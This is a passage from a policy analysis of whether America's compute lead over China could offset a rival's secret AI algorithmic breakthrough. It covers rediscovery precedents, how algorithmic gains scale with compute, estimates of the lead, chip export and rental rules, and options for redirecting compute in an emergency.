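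In recent years, AI has looked more like the Dreadnought than the jet engine, since several laboratories matched o1 within months without access to OpenAI's code. Stolen information would also be especially useful to American laboratories, because they already build the same kind of system and might need only the missing piece. That advantage would shrink if the breakthrough were as different from language models as the one Byrnes expects. The jet engine would look like a better comparison if laboratories hired people who knew a rival's method and still failed to reproduce it.

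### Independent rediscovery

Rediscovery needs no contact with the original discoverer, so it can happen in a hostile state as well as in a neighboring company. It is also the route whose speed is hardest to estimate. Cryptography offers two useful cases because its secrets, like AI algorithms, are mathematical methods that need no factory.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for people to send each other coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Four years later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method and published it. GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997. Another method stayed secret for about 16 years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, and they kept quiet about it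 at the request of the National Security Agency. Academics published the technique in 1990.

Outsiders needed about four years in one case and sixteen in the other. Rediscovery in AI should be faster, because far more people work on it than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and a state with a large compute lead can test many more ideas. But the MIT researchers had a strong hint, a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman that described what such a method would do and challenged others to find one. A state whose rival had a hidden breakthrough would have no such hint. Both cases also eventually became public, and nobody can count the methods that outsiders have never found.

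### Why the side with fewer chips might keep quiet

The side with less compute has a strong reason for secrecy, because a private method narrows the gap in effective compute only until the other side adopts it too. That gives Chinese laboratories a reason to hide their best ideas from American ones. But Luong wrote in March 2026 that most Chinese laboratories released their models' parameters and code, and that methods they had developed or refined had become standard across the industry.

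Luong attributes China's openness partly to the value of having many users. More than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen, and the people who adapt Qwen help improve the next version. Beijing also supports open development because it wants AI used throughout the economy and less dependence on foreign technology. A company short of chips has another reason to publish its model, since customers can then run it on their own machines. Chinese companies also give up less revenue by publishing than American ones would, because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to its shortage of chips.

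DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that publishing earns respect and attracts good researchers. His point about secrecy implies that new methods spread quickly, as supporters of the hedge also expect.

These are good reasons for publishing a method worth a factor of 1.2 or 2. A company with such a method is competing mainly for users and staff, and others would probably find it soon anyway. A method worth a factor of 10 would be harder to give away, and the Chinese government might not leave the choice to the company. Current openness is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a large breakthrough. It is also consistent with laboratories publishing their modest discoveries and keeping the best ones.

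Some Chinese AI practices became less open during 2025. Alibaba did not release the parameters of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, though it continued to release smaller models. According to press reports early that year, DeepSeek held the passports of some employees, and Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The travel limits matter more to the hedge than the closed model does, because paying users can still see how good Qwen3-Max is, whereas a researcher who can't travel is unlikely to take a job in California or discuss a technique informally at a conference abroad.

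American laboratories had already become secretive, and they became more so. Press reports in 2025 said that Google's DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Meta had long released its Llama models for download, but Luong cites reports that it might keep its next flagship model private. These changes make it harder for Chinese laboratories to learn American methods by reading, but they don't help the United States learn Chinese methods.

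### When the clock starts

Laboratories have needed four to nine months to match a visible result. To match a hidden method, they would first have to wait for a clue. If that clue took 12 to 18 months, as Mansfield's leaks did, the total would be 16 to 27 months. If it took four years, the gap between Cocks and the MIT researchers, the total would be 52 to 57 months. Both totals may be too low, because a laboratory that has only a rumor can't test its attempts against the original.

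A state can't calculate how long a rival's breakthrough will stay secret, because it doesn't know when the rival made it. American intelligence misjudged the Soviet bomb partly for that reason. In July 1949 it estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion within days, so the Soviet Union couldn't hide the test itself.

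Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a new AI method leaves no radioactive dust for others to detect, and its owner can disguise the benefits. During the Second World War, Britain read many of the messages that Germany enciphered on its Enigma machines. Before attacking some of the supply convoys it had located this way, Britain sent out reconnaissance aircraft so that the convoys' crews would think they had been spotted from the air. Germany kept using Enigma until the end of the war. A state with a hidden breakthrough could similarly release ordinary models to the public and keep its best one for research, hacking or intelligence work. The other side would then start to respond only when someone realised that the state's successes needed a better explanation, which could be well after the method was discovered and first used.

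A halt in publication sometimes reveals secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin in a letter that they were probably working on a bomb. He could infer this because physicists normally published such work. If DeepSeek stopped describing its methods, American analysts might reasonably wonder why. They could learn less from its silence if many other Chinese laboratories had also stopped publishing for ordinary commercial reasons.

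## Whether an algorithmic advance multiplies compute or replaces it

If the secret gets out and the side with more chips can run its rival's method, the hedge depends on how well that method works at a larger scale. The comparisons so far used a single compute multiplier for each method, as if it helped small and large training runs equally. Some methods do, but others help large runs more, and a few help only small ones.

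### What happens to a lead of eight

To allow for this, let the multiplier depend on the compute in use, C:

m(C) = k × C^s

A method's gain at compute C can be written as a multiplier m(C) proportional to C^s. The exponent s is zero if the method helps every run equally, positive if the gain grows with scale, and negative if it shrinks. Effective compute is C × m(C), so once both sides have the method, an L-fold lead in chips becomes an L^(1+s)-fold lead in effective compute.

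In the table, A has eight units of compute and B has one. B's secret method makes its compute ten times as effective, which puts B ahead by 10 to 8 until A copies the method.

| Gain from the method | s | Multiplier for B | Multiplier for A | Effective compute after copying | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with scale | 0.39 | 10 | 22 | 179 against 10 | 18 to 1 |
| Same at every scale | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 against 10 | 8 to 1 |
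| Shrinks with scale | −0.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 28 against 10 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Helps only small systems | −1 | 10 | 1.25 | 10 against 10 | None |

Once A copies B's method, it can't end up behind, because it can use an eighth of its chips to train the same system B trained. It would still have the other seven-eighths for running more copies or trying other ideas. But the hedge is supposed to restore A's lead, and a method that helps only small systems would leave the two sides with equally good systems.

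### Gains that grow with scale

The exponent of 0.39 follows from experiments that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that it replaced. They trained small versions of each, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to a formula:

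loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, and 1.9 is the part no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. So if a transformer developer multiplies its compute by 8, an LSTM developer has to multiply its own by 8^(0.093/0.067), or about 18, to keep up.

That is a lead of 18 to 1 measured in the old method's compute, but a rival that also had the transformer would need only eight times its own chips to catch up. By the same formula, eight times the compute removes about 13% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and about 18% of a transformer's, so the larger side gains only moderately more in quality from the copy.

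The gains accumulate over several years as compute budgets grow. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gap to 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. They identify one other change whose value rose with scale, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. This correction and the transformer together account for 88% of their estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, a tiny run by modern standards, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

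Most other improvements were small and about equally useful at every scale. When the researchers restored four older components that later transformers had replaced, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that methods which don't depend on extra compute gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. A rival would struggle to overcome an eightfold compute lead with these methods alone.

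The size of the scale effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight older GPUs over three days and extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same change would turn an eightfold lead into one between 14-fold and 24-fold. They also found little earlier work on training large LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

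Later research mostly supports the same conclusion. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes changes to the transformer whose multiplier rises with scale, reaching 1.55 at 10^20 operations. Gundlach and colleagues had treated mixture-of-experts designs, the kind DeepSeek uses, as a constant twofold gain. But Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20, both rising with compute. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, the design that made DeepSeek famous for efficiency gives a larger gain to a company with more chips.

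Nobody has made a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Tillman expects reinforcement learning to favor scale, because training can reinforce success only on tasks the model sometimes completes, and because small models level off early. He calls the evidence only suggestive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the record, in which researchers found methods suited to large runs because their budgets kept growing. Developers who expected to stay short of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The transformer's history comes from companies that could buy more chips each year, so it may be a poor guide to what a rival under a long embargo would find.

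### How much of the progress is data

Gundlach and colleagues left better training data out of their total because they thought the estimates too uncertain, though it may be the largest item. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and works in a broadly similar way. Ho doubts that better designs can explain a gain that large. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both played an important part, but he isn't sure that even these explain all of it.

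Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes what Ho considers the strongest case that better data explains most algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on loosely filtered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on heavy filtering, examples written by experts and text generated by stronger models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested part of this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that the recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible,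 which an experiment on small models can't show.

They also suspect that gains from better data fade as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, but a large one can learn something from almost everything. Experiments in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), on models that learn from captioned images, support this. Keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best on the smallest compute budget, but stricter filters lost their advantage as the budget rose, up to twentyfold, because the model kept seeing the same examples. Filtering therefore had a negative s in these experiments. A side with more compute could copy the filter and loosen it, but it would gain less than the inventor did.

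Distillation favors the follower, but Ho points out that a developer can't use it to go beyond the best teacher. It reduces the compute needed to reach a level the teacher has already reached. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If much of the measured progress is distillation, B can follow A closely without having any method that would put it ahead.

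Byrnes gives the lowest estimate of progress in the learning algorithms themselves. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest to better data, distillation, methods for handling longer texts, and engineering for particular hardware. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests and cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

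These disagreements change how much time a compute lead gives. An eightfold lead equals about 11 months of progress at Ho's rate of ten times a year, two years at RAND's rate of a halving every eight months, and almost eight years at Byrnes's 30% a year. A rival looking for a better design without help from the leader's models should probably expect a rate closer to Byrnes's than to Ho's.

Averages can hide large gaps between individual companies, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with 7.5-fold from methods that developers shared. But because of differences in private technology, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, which is more than the American compute lead over China. That is the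 widest gap in the sample, so the gap between two leading laboratories may be smaller, and weaker developers could presumably close much of theirs by copying ordinary good practice.

### Who can find a large advance

B also needs enough compute to make the discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 methods found in Meta's Llama 3 models or DeepSeek's V3, by adding up the training runs in each method's original paper and noting the hardware. About half would have been possible with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer paper used one machine with eight chips.

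Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. His figures suggest that a side with few chips can make a discovery as large as the transformer, which would be more useful to a side with many chips. This is the most favorable scenario for the hedge, provided the side with more chips learns of the discovery.

However, the compute behind new methods rose about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a meaningful amount of training. If the trend continues, a typical method in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his totals leave out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that a method holds up in a large run. He also had no access to the methods that closed laboratories keep secret.

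Those later checks could be a serious obstacle for B. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make results worse. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that, conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), several procedures for adjusting a model's parameters during training performed about equally well in small runs but differed in larger ones, where the best one's multiplier kept rising, to about 1.4.

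Tillman concludes that larger budgets make such methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would soon notice. If he is right, A is most likely to find the methods that would best suit its own chips. A has the least reason to look for a method that helps only small systems, so B might keep one of those secret for much longer.

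### Did scarcity produce DeepSeek's methods?

The press is again reporting the argument that a chip shortage leads to better ideas. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group. Burke says Chinese laboratories reduced the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude" because they couldn't make up for an inefficient technique with more compute, as American ones initially did.

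DeepSeek's best-known contribution of this kind is latent attention, published in May 2024. It belongs to a line of work that began when chips were plentiful. Byrnes traces this work from a 2019 method that saved memory but lowered quality, to grouped-query attention, a 2023 refinement by American researchers that recovered part of the quality, and then to DeepSeek's version, which recovered more. Of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, and he thinks the company's share is probably overstated because developers tend to cite themselves.

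Three of the five methods in Barnett's list that took the most compute to develop are DeepSeek's: latent attention, its mixture-of-experts design, and its way of training a model to predict several fragments of text at once. Each took between 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 3,000 to 4,000 times as many as the transformer paper. Scarcity may well explain why DeepSeek worked so hard to reduce memory use and cost, but a laboratory truly starved of compute could not have run those experiments.

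A tenfold saving on attention is equivalent to less than a tenfold increase in compute, because attention is only part of what a model computes. The saving matters most for long texts, which American companies process in large amounts, so nothing about it suggests that only small users can exploit it.

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies repeated American companies' accusation of distillation, and said the practice had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called this groundless. The article also cites Larridin, a measurement company, which finds that some Chinese models do about 75% of its clients' engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American cost. Prices depend on profit margins as well as compute, so this is weak evidence of how efficiently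 either side trains its models.

### Ways an advance could escape the hedge

Extra compute can stop being useful. In the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, loss can never fall below 1.9, and each further increase in compute lowers it by less. At 10^22 operations, a transformer developer with eight times its rival's compute gets a loss about 0.14 lower. At 10^28, far beyond anything the experiments tested, the difference would be only about 0.04. That might still matter, since a small drop in loss can bring a new skill. The limit is clearer on particular tasks. If both sides' systems find every flaw in a piece of software, the side with more compute can check more software at once but gains nothing from having a larger system.

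The data wall that Aschenbrenner expected would be another ceiling. Patel and Han note that developers can improve a fixed collection of web pages only so far, and they did not test how well AI-generated text can extend it. If B's secret were a way past the wall, A's surplus compute would become useful again once A copied it, so this kind of ceiling would harm A mainly until it caught up.

Limits on engineering improvements favor A. Byrnes points out that a chip can't do more than 100% of its rated work and that developers can't store a number in less than one bit. He thinks careful engineering might give a factor of 20 over a hasty first version, but only about 3 over one that engineers have already spent months improving. If B's secret were an engineering improvement and A's engineers were competent, it would not overcome an eightfold lead.

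Some methods may depend on something that A can't copy from a description. Byrnes thinks that proprietary expert data reduces the compute needed to reach a given level, but only for the companies that have the data. If B's breakthrough consisted of a training procedure and a large collection of such data, and only the procedure leaked, A would have to hire its own experts and rebuild the collection, which money would help with more than chips. A method can also depend on particular hardware. FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation to suit the memory of modern chips, tripled the speed of some training setups but helped others much less. A method that B designed around its own chips might lose part of its value on A's, and A would also need time to move its work from one type of chip to another.

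The worst case is a new approach that needs very little compute, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. The experiments on transformers can't rule this out, because they measure improvements to the existing approach. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has come more from rare changes of design than from steady refinement. The one such change they measured helped more at larger scale, but a single example is weak evidence about the next one.

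HMS Dreadnought is an example of an invention that made existing equipment less useful. The ship entered service with the Royal Navy in December 1906, with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that made it faster than any other battleship. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than Germany, so the new ship shrank the advantage Britain got from its lead. Germany put its first comparable ship, the Nassau, into service in October 1909. Both countries had started almost from zero in the new type, but Britain had more shipyards and more factories for guns and engines. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones, a narrower margin than it had held in older battleships.

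Britain lost much of the value of its existing ships but kept its capacity to build new ones. As with the Gloire, a new training method would usually make only A's existing models obsolete, because its chips would still work. But if the method needed a kind of chip that A did not own, A's chips would lose much of their value, as the old battleships did. A's lead would then depend on who could make the new chips faster, and Britain's advantage in that kind of contest took years to show.

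## How large the compute lead is and how quickly it can be redirected

Britain needed years to turn its extra shipyards into a clear lead in dreadnoughts. Chips are easier to reuse than shipyards, because their owner can stop one training run and start another. The benefit to the United States depends on how many chips it has, who controls them, and what they are being used for when it learns of a rival's method.

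### Counting the lead

Published estimates of the American compute lead over China range from about 3:1 to about 50:1. The lowest is in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, gives an estimate near the middle, and 80,000 Hours gives the highest. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

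| Estimate | What it counts | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Share of the world's advanced compute in 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Share of the world's AI compute in 2025 | 6 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute that the top laboratories own or rent in 2026 | 16 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | New AI compute that each country makes | 50 to 1 |

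Harithas projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China. He counted slow and fast chips equally, and about 1.9 million of China's were H20s and B20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. He notes that the gap in computing power is therefore wider than the gap in chip numbers. But he left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap.

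The AI Futures Project put the American share of advanced chips at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, and expected both to hold through 2027. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and compute cost them about 60% more. Together, the differences in spending and cost would give American companies about 6.4 times as much new compute, close to RAND's ratio.

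80,000 Hours describes the 16 to 1 ratio as a comparison of the two countries. ChinaTalk attributes it to the Institute for Progress and says it compares the top laboratories on each side, including the compute that the Chinese ones rent. If ChinaTalk is right, the figure is more relevant to the hedge than a national ratio, because a laboratory would have to run the new method. The ratio may be so large because China's chips are divided among more companies that are far from the frontier, or because the American lead has grown since 2024. Epoch AI's estimates also show a large gap between individual companies, with Anthropic spending more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

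The 50 to 1 ratio compares American and Chinese chip production, and China narrows that gap by using American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Without them, a US compute lead of 16 to 1 would become 48 to 1, so the two estimates agree closely.

All these figures may overstate or understate China's compute. Harithas expects Beijing to hide both strengths and weaknesses, for example by building a large cluster at an aluminium smelter, where its electricity use would attract little attention.

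### What a lead is worth in months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress converted the sixteenfold compute lead into a lead of about 13 months by looking at how AI capabilities had risen with compute in the past. 80,000 Hours compares the 6.5 months that Chinese companies regain through distillation to giving them four times as many chips.

Four is the square root of 16, and 6.5 is half of 13, so each doubling of compute seems to be worth the same amount of time:

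months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

The same formula gives the value of a secret method, because a compute multiplier is also a ratio. RAND's and MIRI's estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls give different conversions.

| Ratio or multiplier | Institute for Progress, 3.25 months per doubling | MIRI, 2 to 2.9 months | RAND, 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2 to 3 months | 8 months |
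| 4 | 6.5 months | 4 to 6 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 7 to 10 months | 27 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 8 to 12 months | 32 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 13 to 19 months | 53 months |

MIRI's rates of progress are for followers, who can copy a leader. A rival with a new method and no one to copy might progress more slowly, as in RAND's column, and the same multiplier would then equal more months of progress.

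The 13-month estimate is hard to check because nobody has observed Chinese AI without distillation. Subtracting 6.5 months leaves 6.5, close to the seven-month average lag Epoch AI measured, but the estimate doesn't explain the two months ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a lower figure from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. That would widen the three to six months the article reports to at most about a year.

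If the conversion is roughly right, a Chinese laboratory could close a seven-month gap with a secret algorithmic advance that multiplied its effective compute by about 4.5, rather than 16. In practice it would need somewhat more than 4.5, because distillation can't take a laboratory past the model it distills from. The threshold therefore lies somewhere between 4.5 and 16.

Anthropic claims that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the same formula, a 12-month lead corresponds to a compute lead of about 13 to 1, which American laboratories already have. A 24-month lead would take about 170 to 1, or much slower progress in methods.

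### How China gets American chips

American and Dutch rules keep the best chip-making machines out of China, and since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes for the rest.

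China can still buy American chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are usually sold for gaming and design and perform just below the export limits. Export licences therefore have a less predictable effect on the compute lead than one might expect, because the buyer's government also influences purchases.

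Smugglers bring in some of the rest. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reports that American officials have often taken months to act on warnings.

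Renting is the largest channel. Export rules long covered the chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they couldn't buy at home. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, though most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet might have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

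The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Singh also reports former OpenAI researcher Will DePue's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell to China.

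### The rental rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this kind of renting. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give too much computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and linked data centres count as one.

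Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, though American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt. The rule does not limit renting for online shops' and social networks' recommendation systems. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must also identify their end users. It says the rule took effect immediately, while Singh gave the date as 19 November.

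The first reported effects that Ahmed describes include the delays at Z.ai and, according to Bloomberg, spare computing capacity in the region. These reports appeared before the 90 days had passed, so customers or data centres may have been acting early.

The formula suggests that the rule will add only a little to the lead. If it removed every rented chip and Chinese companies could replace none, a lead of 16 to 1 would become about 21 to 1 where rentals supplied a quarter of Chinese compute, or 24 to 1 where they supplied a third. That would be worth between one and two months, compared with 6.5 months for ending distillation. The real effect should be smaller because the rule allows licences and small rentals. Chips freed by the rule could also help American companies, since Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027.

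Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

### Many companies against one national project

Total US compute overstates what the country could quickly devote to a single method, because competing companies own most of the chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, not all of it used for AI, and that OpenAI had 5 to 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, into one national AI project.

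A Chinese project that pooled the country's chips would have at least as much compute as OpenAI and two-thirds as much as Google. America has a 5 to 1 lead over China in compute, but Google, the best-equipped American company, would have only a 1.5 to 1 lead over that project. A secret method that doubled the value of China's compute would then put China ahead, unless the American companies pooled their chips too.

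China already has some means of pooling its computing power. Harithas describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share computing power across the country. Its target was 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). He compares this with roughly 8,840 exaflops for five American companies at the end of 2024, but the target covers only one state network, not all of China's compute, and he suspects it may have been a deliberate feint. He thinks China can already build clusters of 100,000 chips, about the size of the largest American training runs when he wrote, and could keep up as clusters grew several times larger. He expects a single model to need millions of chips by 2030, and pooling would then no longer be enough.

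More recent evidence makes a pooled Chinese project look less threatening. The Hindustan Times article reports that each American technology giant has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. To pool its chips, China would also have to take them from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies that use them to serve customers and still release competing models. But some of the American giants rent out much of their compute, so their totals don't show how much they could devote to one model.

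### From a learned method to a model in use

An American laboratory that learned of a Chinese method would probably have enough compute to experiment with it. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to work that is easier to interrupt than a service customers depend on. A follower should also need fewer experiments than the inventor, because it can skip ideas the inventor has already ruled out.

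Adapting the method's code to different chips could take longer. DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's newest system for linking chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, and that common machine-learning software supports it less well. An American team copying a method designed for Huawei's chips would have faster links, so the move should be easier than the reverse. But the team would gain less from the method if its main benefit was sending less data between chips.

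The American stock is also mixed. Harithas's 14.3 million includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, and engineers may have to rewrite parts of a program for each type. If DePue is right that leading Chinese companies train on Nvidia's chips, a method from one of them might run on American clusters with few changes.

Training the new model is probably the slowest step after that. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 58 days on 2,000 chips. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 chips would finish it in 28 hours. The real run would take longer, because many training steps have to happen in order and the chips have to exchange results. Even so, a side with many more chips could match its rival's model much faster than it could surpass it. A run large enough to restore the whole lead might take the three months assumed in the earlier illustration.

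The new model also needs chips to run on, and most chips are already in use. A cloud company that cut off its customers would lose revenue and might break contracts. A company can replace its own model with a better one on the same chips, but another laboratory's model would need chips that someone else is using. So a company that learned the method could put it to use more easily than a government could spread it across the industry.

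### What the government can order

Export controls let Washington decide who may not have American chips. They don't tell the American owners what to run on theirs.

The closest thing the US government has to a power to redirect private companies' computing is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. The act might well cover an order for computing time, since that would resemble an ordinary cloud contract. Forcing a laboratory to hand its training code to a competitor, or to train a model its own staff didn't want to build, would be much harder to justify as filling a contract.

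In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had given him no such authority. A president who took over data centres without authority from Congress would face the same objection, and a lawsuit could use up much of the time the seizure was meant to save. The Defense Production Act also allows companies to cooperate under voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law, which could let laboratories share a copied method, but only if they wanted to.

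### Preparing before the news arrives

The cheapest measure would be a standing team that reproduces foreign methods as they appear. Barnett's estimates of the compute used to develop recent methods suggest that such a team could do much of its work on few chips. Salaries would cost more than compute, and the team would take skilled people away from new research. It would work best inside a frontier laboratory, where it could use the laboratory's code and large clusters. A government team would lack both but could publish its results for everyone, though the rival could then read them too.

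A government could also pay companies to keep compute in reserve. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, reserving 100,000 chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year. ChinaTalk points out that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. By the formula, holding back 10% of all American compute would shorten the lead by about two weeks, and holding back half would shorten it by a little over three months. Owners could still run low-priority work on the reserved chips and stop it on short notice.

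Under a surge-access agreement, customers would keep using the chips until an emergency. The American military has had a similar arrangement with airlines, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, since the early 1950s. Member airlines promise planes for emergencies in return for government business in peacetime, and the Pentagon called on them for the Gulf War and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. An equivalent for compute would need rules about which customers lose service, how much compensation they receive, and which laboratory gets the chips.

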